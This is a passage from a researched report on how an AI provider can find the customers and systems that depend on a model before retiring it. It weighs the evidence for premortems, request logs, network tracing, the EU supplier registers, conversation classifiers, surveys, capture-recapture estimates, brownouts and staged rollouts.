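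The recovery in confidence could even be a problem, because a long list of risks can look more complete than it is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, with six of the twelve causes removed from one branch. The managers gave very little probability to "all other" causes, when they should have given much more if they were aware of the missing ones. A team that has listed 40 risks and written a response to each may likewise stop looking for others.

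### Do teams find better risks?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether the risks were real. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project and recommend changes to the plan. The project would add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse.

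The project was based on a historical case. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality" risk. The panel also checked whether the teams had found the "black swans", serious and hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the original project. Premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the black swans. They also proposed better changes to the plan.

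This is the best evidence in favour of premortems, but it has limits. At that team size, 101 people make between 17 and 25 teams, so each method had about a dozen teams at most. All the teams worked on the same project, so the result might not hold for others. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, claims only that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. Keysor and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier experiments, which found that people produce fewer unique ideas brainstorming in groups than working alone. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as such teams usually do, the premortem teams may have done better partly because they wrote in silence first. A provider could get that benefit by having people write down ideas alone before talking, without asking them to imagine a disaster.

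An experiment with 52 US Army cadets measured performance instead of lists. The cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method of reviewing a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less fixated on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. Planning a model retirement differs from these exercises, in which cadets learned within minutes whether a plan had worked and the plan concerned only their own team. The effects of a retirement may take months to become clear, and most will occur in other people's organisations.

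The premortem has less of an advantage over other ways of imagining what could go wrong. When 72 members of university organisations evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave no more reasons or solutions than those who imagined a worst case. In another experiment, with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with time for both may find more than it would with either alone.

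### Blame, and what teams do with the list

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people. In the first three, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions for fantasy football and 615 set themselves a health goal. The fourth was a pilot in which 85 people solved anagrams. Each study compared the premortem with two alternatives, such as imagining success, imagining an outcome that could be good or bad, or doing nothing. Everyone except those who did nothing listed at least two reasons for the outcome they had imagined. People could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

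The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, people who did a premortem more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to take action.

These people were judging their own chances, mostly in games, so a team assessing a shared plan may behave differently. The shift in blame could still mislead a provider, whose staff might write that a rival launched a better model that week. But a provider needs to know about some outside causes. Staff who write "Customers ignored our emails" are blaming the customers, but their answer could also lead the provider to find another way of reaching them.

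Teams may not act on the risks they find, either. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in a year-long project to develop a computer game. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, such as having too many levels, yet few teams scaled their games back. The study had no comparison group, so the teams might have cut even less without the exercise. But it suggests that premortems would have done little for a project like Phoenix, where the executives already knew what was missing.

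### The Savannah River data

EFCOG's review covers almost eight years of premortems on real projects. Participants in the 39 Savannah River sessions it includes identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range from 11 to 60.

For some projects, EFCOG also had data on the risks that later reviews added. In these reviews, staff went through each part of the project, such as design, construction and testing, often using lists of topics as prompts. The projects' official risk registers ended up with 425 risks, 313 (74%) from the premortem and 112 from the later reviews.

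EFCOG graded the severity of the risks in 19 projects and found that the premortem had picked up serious risks as well as minor ones. About 13% of the risks it picked up were high, 41% moderate and 40% low, and the other 6% were force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control. EFCOG gives the same percentages for the risks that the later reviews added. Two separate lists would rarely match so exactly, so one of the charts may be wrong.

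The 74% figure overstates how much better the premortem was, because the premortem came first. Whichever method goes first gets the credit for the obvious risks, and the second can only add to the list. If the staff had started with the structured reviews, those might have supplied most of the register. The two methods would have to work independently for a fair comparison. A team could then also estimate how many risks both had missed, with a formula that ecologists use to count fish:

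total risks ≈ (risks found by the premortem × risks found by the review) ÷ risks found by both

If a premortem finds 30 risks, a separate review finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The two lists cover 38 different risks, so about 12 are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because colleagues tend to notice the same things.

EFCOG's paper also recommends the premortem as a best practice. It reports no significant problems with the method and gives no figures to support its claim that other methods find only a fraction as many risks. Most importantly, the review did not check which of the risks came true. By its measures, a team that listed 60 risks in three hours would look very efficient even if none of them were real. EFCOG does advise against making the premortem a project's only risk assessment.

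### Premortems by language models

A provider could ask a language model to run a premortem, or thousands of them, one for each type of customer. Research from 2025 and 2026 offers only limited support for this approach, and most of the studies tested something slightly different.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, studied whether models can predict which questions will matter to a forecast. They defined a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts of the same event disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They asked a model to predict the cruxes for 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, using eleven prompts, one of which was a premortem. They then had a model forecast each event about 30 times and compared the forecasts in pairs to extract the actual cruxes.

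The researchers grouped cruxes that amounted to the same question. About 40% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, but when the researchers shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random, 71% did. The predictions therefore matched the actual cruxes less often than they would have by chance, because the two sets tended to be about different things. For example, when asked about a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, the model predicted that the crux would be whether the airline could keep enough cash. The forecasts actually differed on several points, including a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from the airline's accounts.

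This result pools all eleven prompts, so it doesn't show whether the premortem was better or worse than the rest. The model that made the predictions had also seen none of the web pages the forecasts drew on. However, the researchers found a similar gap for 59 basketball games where the same reports were available at both stages (13% against 39% by chance). They compared the predictions with the models' own later reasoning, not with actual outcomes. A provider might do better to have a model plan the same retirement many times and look for assumptions that differ between the plans, but Reber and colleagues have not tried their method on plans.

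Premortem prompts don't seem to make language models' forecasts more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested one that combined a premortem with imagined scenarios and found no significant improvement. Most of the other prompts made little difference, although mentioning base rates (how often similar events happen) helped slightly.

The results were better in a simulation. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 ran structured checks for possible failures before writing each plan. Over 100 tasks, this reduced failures by an average of about 1.5 per task, including 0.6 latent failures (95% interval 0.35 to 0.82), which do not show up immediately. The researchers could count failures because they had a model of the simulated world, but no provider has a comparable model of its customers.

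*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "premortem reasoning" to mean a way of making a model's own answers safer. The model lists the harms an answer might do, considers their consequences and then writes the answer. On a test of professional ethics in law, medicine and finance, prompting the open-weight model Qwen-3-8B to reason this way cut the harmfulness of its answers from 3.12 to 2.02 on a scale of 1 to 5. The method could make a new model's advice less dangerous, but it would not show a provider who depends on the old one.

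It is also hard to test whether a model can find risks that people miss. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes AI agents that brainstorm risks together, and uses lists from 45 practitioners as the benchmark. A real risk that all 45 overlooked would not count in an agent's favor on this benchmark, and an unmapped dependency is likely to be that kind of risk.

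Past events make poor tests of a model's foresight because its training data may include accounts of them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on 30 Kickstarter projects that were still raising money. Asking a current model for a premortem of the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o would likewise prove little, because its training data probably include accounts of the protest.

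### Who is in the room

People in a premortem can write down only what they know or suspect, so the exercise is good at bringing out problems that somebody has noticed but not reported, and much weaker on problems that nobody present could have noticed. Even in a premortem, OpenAI's staff might not have foreseen the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o unless they had invited some of the users attached to it.

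Inviting a few users at random will mostly reveal common dependencies. If a share p of users know about a dependency and the provider invites n of them at random, then:

chance that at least one of them knows = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a provider invites ten users to a premortem, the chance that at least one knows about a given dependency is 89% when a fifth of all users know about it, but only 10% when 1% do. Raising that 10% to 90% would take 230 users. The provider can improve these odds by inviting users who use the model in very different ways.

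The Savannah River teams sometimes add a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions. Hospital researchers went further in a project to improve how an emergency department works with specialists. *A Novel Approach to Care Redesign Collaboration Between Emergency and Specialty Departments* reports that none of the project team's eight members worked in scheduling. The researchers held interviews based partly on the premortem and asked team members who else they should talk to. They interviewed 18 people, including three from scheduling. A provider could similarly ask each customer to name someone who uses the model's output but has never seen the API.

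Even the right people may not speak up in a premortem. *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, by Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, describes a premortem for healthcare teams at five US Veterans Affairs sites, in which people wrote to one another instead of talking. The aim was to make everyone comfortable enough to contribute, and to involve the people receiving the programme early on.

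No published study appears to have compared the dependencies identified in a premortem with those that later came to light, for AI models or any other system. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest, but their teams looked for surprises from a past project. The case for using premortems to find dependencies therefore rests on one fairly small experiment about risks in general, and on the plausible idea that people know things their managers have not asked about.

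### A premortem for retiring a model

Suppose a provider plans to shut down a widely used model in eight months and to announce this in two. It should hold the premortem before the announcement, while it can still change the date. EFCOG recommends early sessions for a similar reason, and because criticism is less embarrassing before much work has been done. Outside guests would have to keep the plan confidential. If that is impractical, the provider could hold the session just after the announcement, provided it is still willing to move the date.

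About 15 people is a manageable number. Perhaps six could be staff, including someone from customer support and someone who works with cloud resellers. The others should be outsiders with little in common: a programmer at a small company, a supplier whose product contains the model, one of that supplier's customers, someone with a job that runs once a quarter, and a few people who use the chat app for personal matters. The provider should pay anyone giving up their own time.

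The briefing would cover which model is being withdrawn, when requests to it will start failing, what will replace it and whether any requests will go to the new model automatically. The facilitator would then describe two failures. In the first, applications broke on the day of the shutdown and the provider had to bring the old model back. In the second, everything seemed fine, but three months later the provider learned that customers had been getting wrong answers since the change. Without the second scenario, people would probably think mostly of error messages.

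The guests could write their reasons online. *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)* describes a session in which five outside participants each filled in their own tab of a shared spreadsheet, then read the other tabs and added any ideas those prompted. Guests should start with their own work, as the clinic staff in the tobacco project did when they imagined that the new procedure had failed at their own site. A question like "why did your quarterly report go wrong?" is easier to answer than one about the provider's whole business.

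Klein has the project manager read out the first reason, which may reassure staff that criticism is welcome. With customers present, it may be better to let them start, because they could hesitate to contradict a company they depend on. The list might include reasons such as these:

| Reason for the failure | Who might know | What the provider could do |
|---|---|---|
| The warning went to a contractor who left last year | A small customer, or support staff | Ask every account for a second contact |
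| A report to a regulator came out with the wrong units | A customer whose job rarely runs | Help the customer try the job on the new model early |
| A supplier changed models without telling a hospital | The hospital | Require suppliers to pass on the notice |
| The new model felt cold to people who used the old one to rehearse difficult conversations | Users of the chat app | Give app users longer notice and a way to compare the models |

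A group this size could produce 40 reasons, so it needs to choose among them. *Stakeholder Perspectives on National Implementation of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* describes a 2024 policy workshop where people listed reasons individually and then agreed on the five most critical risks. In a vote, a dependency that only one guest has will get only one vote, so the provider should also let each guest mark one reason as serious for them, whatever the others think.

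Some customers will exaggerate because they want to keep the old model, so the provider should treat each reason as a lead and ask what would stop working and how long it would take to fix. Someone with the authority to delay the shutdown should attend and reply in writing to each of the top risks by a fixed date. Otherwise the list may have no more effect than the game developers' lists did.

The session would take about 45 person-hours (15 people for three hours), plus preparation. With a little more effort, the provider could also produce the evidence missing from the research. It would keep the list unchanged, record every dependency that came to light in the six months after the shutdown, and work out what share of them had been on the list. It would have to count separately the problems it had prevented, because these would never show up in complaints. To find out whether imagining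 the failure makes any difference, the provider could run premortems for a randomly chosen half of its retirements and, for the other half, just ask similar groups what might go wrong.

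## Finding dependencies through inventories, logs and questions to users

Code, request logs, contracts and conversations can point to dependencies that nobody in a premortem thought of, and a survey can reach far more users than a meeting can. Researchers have measured how accurately some tools trace network traffic and sort conversations. Nobody appears to have measured how well code scans, request logs or surveys identify who depends on an AI model, so the case for using them rests mostly on reasoning about what they can detect.

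### Scanning code

A company can find where it uses a model by searching all its code for the model's name, which usually produces a list of files and line numbers within minutes. The search should find most applications whose programmers wrote the name directly into the source code, as nearly all the programmers in Kim's study had. It also finds jobs that run once a year, which a month of logs would probably miss.

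Someone then has to read the code around each match. Some matches will be harmless, such as a name in a comment or in a list of models the application could use but doesn't. Others will show how the application would fail. For example, anyone who read the dog-breed application's code could have found the fixed answer it gave after an error.

A name search misses applications that read the model's name from a database or from settings kept outside the code. Also searching for the provider's web address and software libraries would find some of these. But no search of a company's own code will find a model inside a supplier's product, a workflow that an employee built in a service like Make, or a user's habit, such as the bookkeeper checking only the dates. Providers can make little use of this method because they can search only the code that customers have made public.

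### Request logs

Logs record the requests that applications sent, including those from applications whose code nobody can find. An entry typically contains the time, the API key, the model's name and the number of tokens. Matching keys to applications is easy if every application has its own key, but if five teams share one, their uses look like a single dependency.

Logs are weakest on rare jobs. If a job runs at regular intervals longer than the period the log covers, then:

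chance that the job appears = days the log covers ÷ days between runs

A job that runs once a quarter has about a 33% chance of appearing in a 30-day log, and a yearly job has about an 8% chance. To catch yearly jobs, a provider needs at least a year of records. It could keep only the number of requests per key and model for that long and still delete the text of the requests after 30 days, which would limit the loss of privacy for customers.

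The timing of requests can suggest that a customer relies on a model. A burst at 2 am on the first of every month probably comes from an automated job, perhaps one with a deadline. But someone still has to ask the customer how much the job matters.

### Tracing network traffic

Large applications often consist of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. An invoicing service may call a document service, which calls a model. The invoicing code contains no reference to the model, and the model's log shows only requests from the document service. A tracing tool records the requests between services and maps them, so an engineer can follow the links from the model back to the invoicing service.

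*Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) compared four such tools on three sample applications with 12 to 29 services each. It measured precision (the share of reported links that were real) and recall (the share of real links that were reported). It tested each application in three network set-ups, because many networks replace a machine's address with another when traffic crosses a boundary. The new address can identify the network but not the machine behind it.

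The table gives the lowest and highest recall across the three applications.

| Tool | Addresses unchanged | Addresses changed on the monitored machines | Addresses also changed outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretta | 79–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coroot | 79–100% | 75–88% | 0–19% |
| Deepflow | 52–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ripple | 71–100% | 71–100% | 71–100% |

Ripple, the researchers' own tool, gives each connection an identifier that survives the change of address. In the simplest set-up, every link the tools reported was real. In the hardest, Coroot missed most links and reported false ones. It reported links in two of the applications, and only 24% of them were real in one and 46% in the other.

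Even with unchanged addresses, no tool found more than 79% of the 34 links in one application, a media service. Tracing can't detect a link between two services that exchange no traffic during the test, as Landau and colleagues explain, so it can miss rare jobs just as logs can. Ripple found three fewer links than the best tools because the researchers started it from one service. It followed connections outwards and never reached the services that weren't connected to that starting point. A company that starts its map from the AI applications it already knows about could miss others for the same reason.

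Ripple can identify both ends of a connection only if it runs on both machines. A customer could map its own services this way, but neither the customer nor the provider could trace traffic into the other's network. Requests to commercial models are also encrypted, so a tracing tool can usually detect that a service contacted a provider but not which model it used. The company would have to combine the map with its request logs.

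Some methods infer dependencies from the timing of traffic, but they also produce false alarms. *CT-NOR* (2012) reports that one such method detected 85% of the true dependencies in a day's web traffic at a setting with a 1% false-positive rate, and 95% at a looser setting with a 10% rate. In a network with 10,000 pairs of machines, of which 100 have a real dependency, the stricter setting would flag 85 real dependencies and 99 false ones (1% of 9,900). The looser setting would find ten more real dependencies, but engineers would have to sort all 95 from 990 false ones.

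### The EU's register of technology suppliers

Contracts can reveal dependencies outside a company's own network. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. Firms submit this register to their supervisors every year. This is probably the largest compulsory mapping of such dependencies.

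The templates are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). A firm lists each contract, the supplier, the type of service and the function (the part of the business) that the service supports. It also has to make several judgements about importance:

| What the firm assesses | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the function is critical or important | Yes; no; not assessed |
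| Impact of discontinuing the function | Low; medium; high; not assessed |
| Target time for restoring the function | A number of hours |
| How easily it could replace the supplier (critical or important functions only) | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable |

These answers come closer to measuring reliance than a count of requests does. If the water utility were a bank, its entries could be "high" and "not substitutable" even though it makes only four requests a year.

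However, the firm assesses the supplier, not the model, so Tursio's moves from one OpenAI model to another would hardly have changed such a register. Even a register of models would miss some if firms updated it only for the annual report, which covers contracts made up to 31 December. Gemini 4 Argon, which will have lasted only nine weeks by mid-December 2026, would appear in neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 one.

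The register follows the supply chain only part of the way down. Each direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and so on. Firms must list every direct supplier, but they list a subcontractor only if it underpins a service that supports a critical or important function, and if its failure would impair the security or continuity of that service. (If the direct supplier belongs to the same group as the firm, the first subcontractor outside the group must always appear.)

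Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from a company that uses an OpenAI model. The software company has rank 1, OpenAI rank 2 and OpenAI's cloud supplier rank 3. If the software writes marketing emails instead, the bank may list only the software company. Tracing further suppliers only for important functions keeps the work manageable, but the bank has to decide which functions are important before it looks for what they depend on. An unmapped dependency may well be in a function that nobody considered important.

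Supervisors have had trouble getting firms to fill in the register properly. In 2026 the EU authorities added checks on the content of the data, after the existing technical ones. Entries that would fail include a supplier named "not applicable" and an identification code with "DUMMY" in the middle (Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*). Malta's financial regulator warned firms that they might have to resubmit a register that its system had already accepted (MFSA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026)).

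Firms also tend to leave the work until late. In Luxembourg, only 40% had submitted their registers by 16 March, about two weeks before the deadline, according to its regulator, CSSF (2026). The German consultancy Advisori says one of the most common errors is to record direct suppliers but not their subcontractors. This is plausible because a bank has to rely on its suppliers for that information, much as the Pentagon's contractors did, though a consultancy has an interest in making the task sound hard.

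An automatic check can catch a supplier called "not applicable", but not a supplier the bank forgot or a "low" entry that should have been "high". Nobody has published a comparison of the registers with what later broke, so how well the two match is unknown.

The registers are more useful for finding suppliers that many firms depend on, because a supplier that appears in thousands of registers will stand out even if some entries are wrong. The EU authorities used them to designate 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, according to PwC Legal (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under direct supervision. Supervisors would then know roughly how many banks have contracts with a given AI developer, but not what any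 of those banks needs the developer's models to do.

### Sorting conversations by purpose

Providers have more direct evidence of what people do with a model, because many of them store users' conversations. Having people read these would invade users' privacy, and there are far too many to read anyway. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to read them instead.

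For each conversation, a model writes a short answer to a question such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar answers, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, or whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad categories to narrow ones.

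In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider could afford one before every model retirement.

Clio would still miss many of the dependencies that matter most in a shutdown. Anthropic's published results exclude all business and API customers, and therefore almost all the software that would break. Clio also leaves out uses that fall below a minimum group size, for which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example. Its definition of private information covers even facts that could identify a 15-person business. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even consequential ones.

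Some of these limits are choices that providers could change. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size, includes some API traffic and can trace results to individual accounts. It also ran Clio to look for unanticipated risks after giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to operate a computer. A provider could search for dependencies in the same way before it retires a model. But customers who accept such access for catching spammers may not accept it for product planning, so the provider should ask their permission first.

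OpenAI's usage research (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) starts from fixed categories instead. A model assigns each conversation to one of 24 topics and decides whether the user is asking for information, having a task done or expressing something. OpenAI releases only summary statistics. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tested what such categories miss. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations, and sorted them both with OpenAI's labels and without fixed categories.

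The second method revealed uses that OpenAI's topics had merged into broader categories, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" topic combines questions about symptoms with questions about religious practice. If a new model became more cautious about medical advice, the change would affect only the people asking about symptoms, but a provider could not tell from the topic's size how large either group was. The participants all did paid online work and were not typical of their countries, so their data can reveal uses that the categories hide but can't be used to estimate how common each use is.

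Neither approach measures reliance. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints the instructions for a classifier that decides whether a message is part of someone's job. The classifier should label "rewrite this HR complaint" 1 and "does ice reduce pimples?" 0. A 1 does not show whether the employee could have rewritten the complaint alone, or whether another model would have done it as well. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use for GPT-4o had the same limitation.

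A provider could use its classifiers to look for signs of dependence. Clio can sort conversations by any attribute a model can extract, so Anthropic could look for users who mention a deadline, a colleague waiting for the result or a failed attempt with another model. Complete histories like those that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected would also reveal tasks that a person repeats every week. These signs are only suggestive, because people may use a model often without relying on it heavily, and a conversation usually ends before its consequences begin.

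### Asking users

Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining Clio with surveys and other research. This is essential for studying reliance, because often only the user knows what would go wrong without the model. Useful questions include what users would do tomorrow morning if the model stopped working, and which other models they have tried for the same task. Asking only whether they use the model adds little to the logs. An interviewer can also follow up on vague answers.

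A survey will miss some of the same people as a retirement notice, because both go to the wrong person when contact details are outdated. It will also miss dependencies that users have not noticed. Tursio, for example, noticed what it needed from GPT-4-32k only when it had to migrate.

A large number of replies can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model and 50 of them have a dependency that would be costly to break. If 30% of customers reply, and two-thirds of those with a costly dependency recognise it, the survey finds only 10 of the 50:

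50 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 10

Even with 300 replies, the provider could miss dependencies among the 700 customers who did not reply. It could check by phoning 50 of them, chosen at random. If two had a costly dependency, that would suggest about 28 among the 700 (4%), though with so few calls the true number could easily be half or double that.

### Estimating what remains unfound

If two methods each produce a list of dependencies, a team can use the overlap to estimate how many both missed. Biologists call this calculation capture-recapture and use it to count wild animals. A team could also apply it to the results of a premortem and a separate review.

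Suppose logs reveal 120 dependencies, a survey reveals 80, and 60 are on both lists. The logs contained 60 of the survey's 80, or 75%. If they contain 75% of all dependencies, the total is 120 ÷ 0.75, which is the same as:

120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160

The two methods together found 140 (120 + 80 − 60), so about 20 remain.

The estimate has a margin of error even when the method works perfectly. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue for reporting a range instead of a single number. In this example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 146 to 174 for the total, so about 6 to 34 dependencies remain to be found.

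That range accounts only for random variation. The formula also assumes that being on one list does not change a dependency's odds of being on the other. Suppose another 100 dependencies run through suppliers' products, so the provider cannot distinguish them in its logs and its survey does not reach their users. The lists and the estimate of 160 would stay the same, but the true total would be 260, with 120 left to find instead of 20.

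The estimate is too low when the same dependencies are hard for both methods to find, even if every dependency has some chance of being found. For example, logs might find 90% of 100 easy dependencies and 30% of 100 hard ones, while a survey finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, the logs find 120, the survey finds 80, and 66 are on both lists (63 easy and 3 hard). The formula then gives 145, although there are 200.

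A provider can easily create this problem by sending the survey only to accounts that appear in its logs, because everything the survey finds may then already be on the first list. The overlap would be 80, the estimate would be 120 × 80 ÷ 80 = 120, and the provider would conclude that it had found everything. It should draw up the two lists separately, for example by recruiting survey participants through resellers, user groups and notices inside the app.

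Other mistakes push the estimate up. Logs list keys and surveys list tasks, so someone has to match the entries that describe the same dependency. If that person misses 10 of the 60 matches, the estimated total rises to 192 and the estimated number still to find rises from 20 to 42. The estimate will also be too high if the methods tend to find different users, for example if logs find mostly automated jobs and a survey finds mostly people who chat.

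Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on a similar problem. In a software inspection, several people separately read a document, such as a specification, and list its defects. The overlap between their lists can indicate how many defects they have all missed. Researchers first applied the method to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

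Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, checked the estimates against documents with known defects. Professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, and the researchers tried every combination of two or more inspectors. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough to use, and with three, even the best was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they reduced with a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

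A provider with only logs and a survey is therefore in the range where the method did badly. It would do better with four lists, perhaps from a search of public code, request logs, interviews and a premortem. For several lists, Briand and colleagues recommend a formula called the jackknife. In its simplest version, for k lists:

estimated total = number found + (number on only one list × (k − 1) ÷ k)

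If four methods find 170 dependencies in total and 60 of these are on only one list, the estimate is 170 + 60 × 3/4 = 215, which leaves about 45 to find. But NASA's inspectors all read the same document, whereas a hospital that doesn't know its software contains a model could be missing from all four of the provider's lists, and the provider couldn't use any formula to count it.

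## Finding dependencies by switching the model off briefly or for a few users

Switching a model off for an hour may reveal a dependency that inventories, logs and surveys missed. If a hospital's software fails during that hour, someone there may look into why.

A provider can also change the model for only a few users, try the new model on copies of real requests, or run customers' tests on it before release. Makers of ordinary software have used similar methods for years and published some of the results.

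### Brownouts

In a brownout, a company announces the date it will shut down a service, then makes requests fail for short periods before that date to reveal who still depends on it. It restores the service after each period, which gives customers time to fix whatever broke.

In 2020, GitHub briefly blocked programs from logging in to its API with a password before ending password logins there permanently. GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020) says the aim was to set off alerts on customers' systems, "assuming there are any". A year later, GitHub used longer brownouts to phase out login details sent inside web addresses (*Brownout Notice*, 2021).

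In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced brownouts for an AI service, GitHub Models, which gave programmers access to models from several companies.

| What GitHub removed | Planned brownouts | Removal date |
|---|---|---|
| Password login to the API | 30 September and 28 October 2020, two periods of three hours each day | 13 November 2020 |
| Login details in web addresses | Three, the last for 48 hours from 11 August 2021, with intermittent errors | 8 September 2021 |
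| GitHub Models | "Brief" interruptions on 16 and 23 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |

A customer who discovered during the second brownout that they depended on GitHub Models had only a week to replace it, and few of the late programmers in Kim's study made their fix that quickly.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found out about the GitHub Models shutdown on 9 August, ten days after it happened, when an automated job that wrote summaries for one of his projects failed. Either the job had not run during the brownouts or he had not noticed it fail. The error message still described the service as "temporarily unavailable as part of a scheduled retirement brownout", so someone who believed it might have waited for the service to come back.

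A brownout message should therefore give the final shutdown date. The type of error matters too, because many programs retry after a temporary error. A program that retries for two hours will get through a one-hour brownout without anyone noticing. For a realistic test, the provider should return the same error it will return after the shutdown, such as Anthropic's 404.

Brownouts are poor at finding rare jobs. Suppose a job runs once in a 720-hour month, and the provider schedules 24 separate hours of brownout in that month. If the job takes a few minutes and is equally likely to run at any time, then:

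chance that a brownout hits the job = 24 ÷ 720 = 0.033, or about 3%

Outages are more likely to catch longer jobs. A three-hour job that calls the model throughout would overlap with one of the 24 outages about 13% of the time (24 × 4 ÷ 720), if the outages are well spread out. This figure assumes that the job runs at a random time, which real jobs do not. GitHub's password brownouts took place between 07:00 and 10:00 and between 16:00 and 19:00 UTC, so they could not have caught a job that ran every night at 02:00.

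A provider could instead reject each API key's first request after a certain date. Over a year, this would affect even jobs that run once a year. It would also interrupt the water utility's work while its staff were preparing a report for the regulator, so the error message would need to include a way to restore access immediately.

A brownout that affects a job reveals the dependency only if someone notices the failure and traces it to the model. During an hour-long brownout, the dog-breed application would have called every dog a Golden Retriever and then gone back to normal. If people notice half of such failures and trace half of those to the model, the chance of discovering the monthly job falls from 3% to under 1%.

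Customers may also mistake a brownout for an ordinary outage. *AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026, not the Wu who studied the GPT-4o protests) records outages at 30 AI and cloud companies. Between January 2025 and October 2026, disruptions to Anthropic's developer services that lasted between an hour and a day totaled 838 hours. OpenAI's totaled 887 hours. That is roughly 40 hours a month for each company, though a disruption does not always stop every request.

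Providers can learn from these real outages without disrupting users any further, for example by asking customers afterwards what stopped working. In *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, the programmer jyn describes discovering that a time-tracking tool at work depended on Cloudflare, which many websites rely on, when Cloudflare had a three-hour outage.

Many of Google's internal systems use a service called Chubby. If Chubby has been more reliable than its target in a given quarter, engineers take it down on purpose. Teams then find out early if they have built something that fails without Chubby, while its builders probably still remember how it works.

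### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a provider gives a change to a small share of users and watches for errors and complaints before extending it to more people. Before retiring a model, the provider could move 1% of users to the replacement.

Suppose 50 users have a dependency that the new model would break, and the provider chooses 1% of all users at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 is among them is:

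1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39, or 39%

It is therefore more likely than not that the rollout will miss all of them. The provider also needs an affected user to notice the problem and report it. If each affected user has a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.999^50 = 0.05, or 5%

To raise this to 90%, the provider would have to include about 45% of users. The new model would then reach 22 or 23 of the 50, so the rollout would protect only slightly more than half of them.

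The calculation assumes that the provider assigns whole accounts to the new model. The provider could instead send 1% of every account's requests to the new model, which would eventually include every busy customer. But a customer who got one odd answer in a hundred would probably take it for normal variation.

Chrome's developers used a staged rollout for a change to cookies, the small files in which websites store information such as whether someone has logged in. By default, Chrome would stop sending many cookies when one website loaded something from another. Some login systems relied on those cookies being sent. Slides by West, who works on Chrome, show that Google announced the change in spring 2019 and aimed to make it that September. Google began the rollout in February 2020 and completed it that August.

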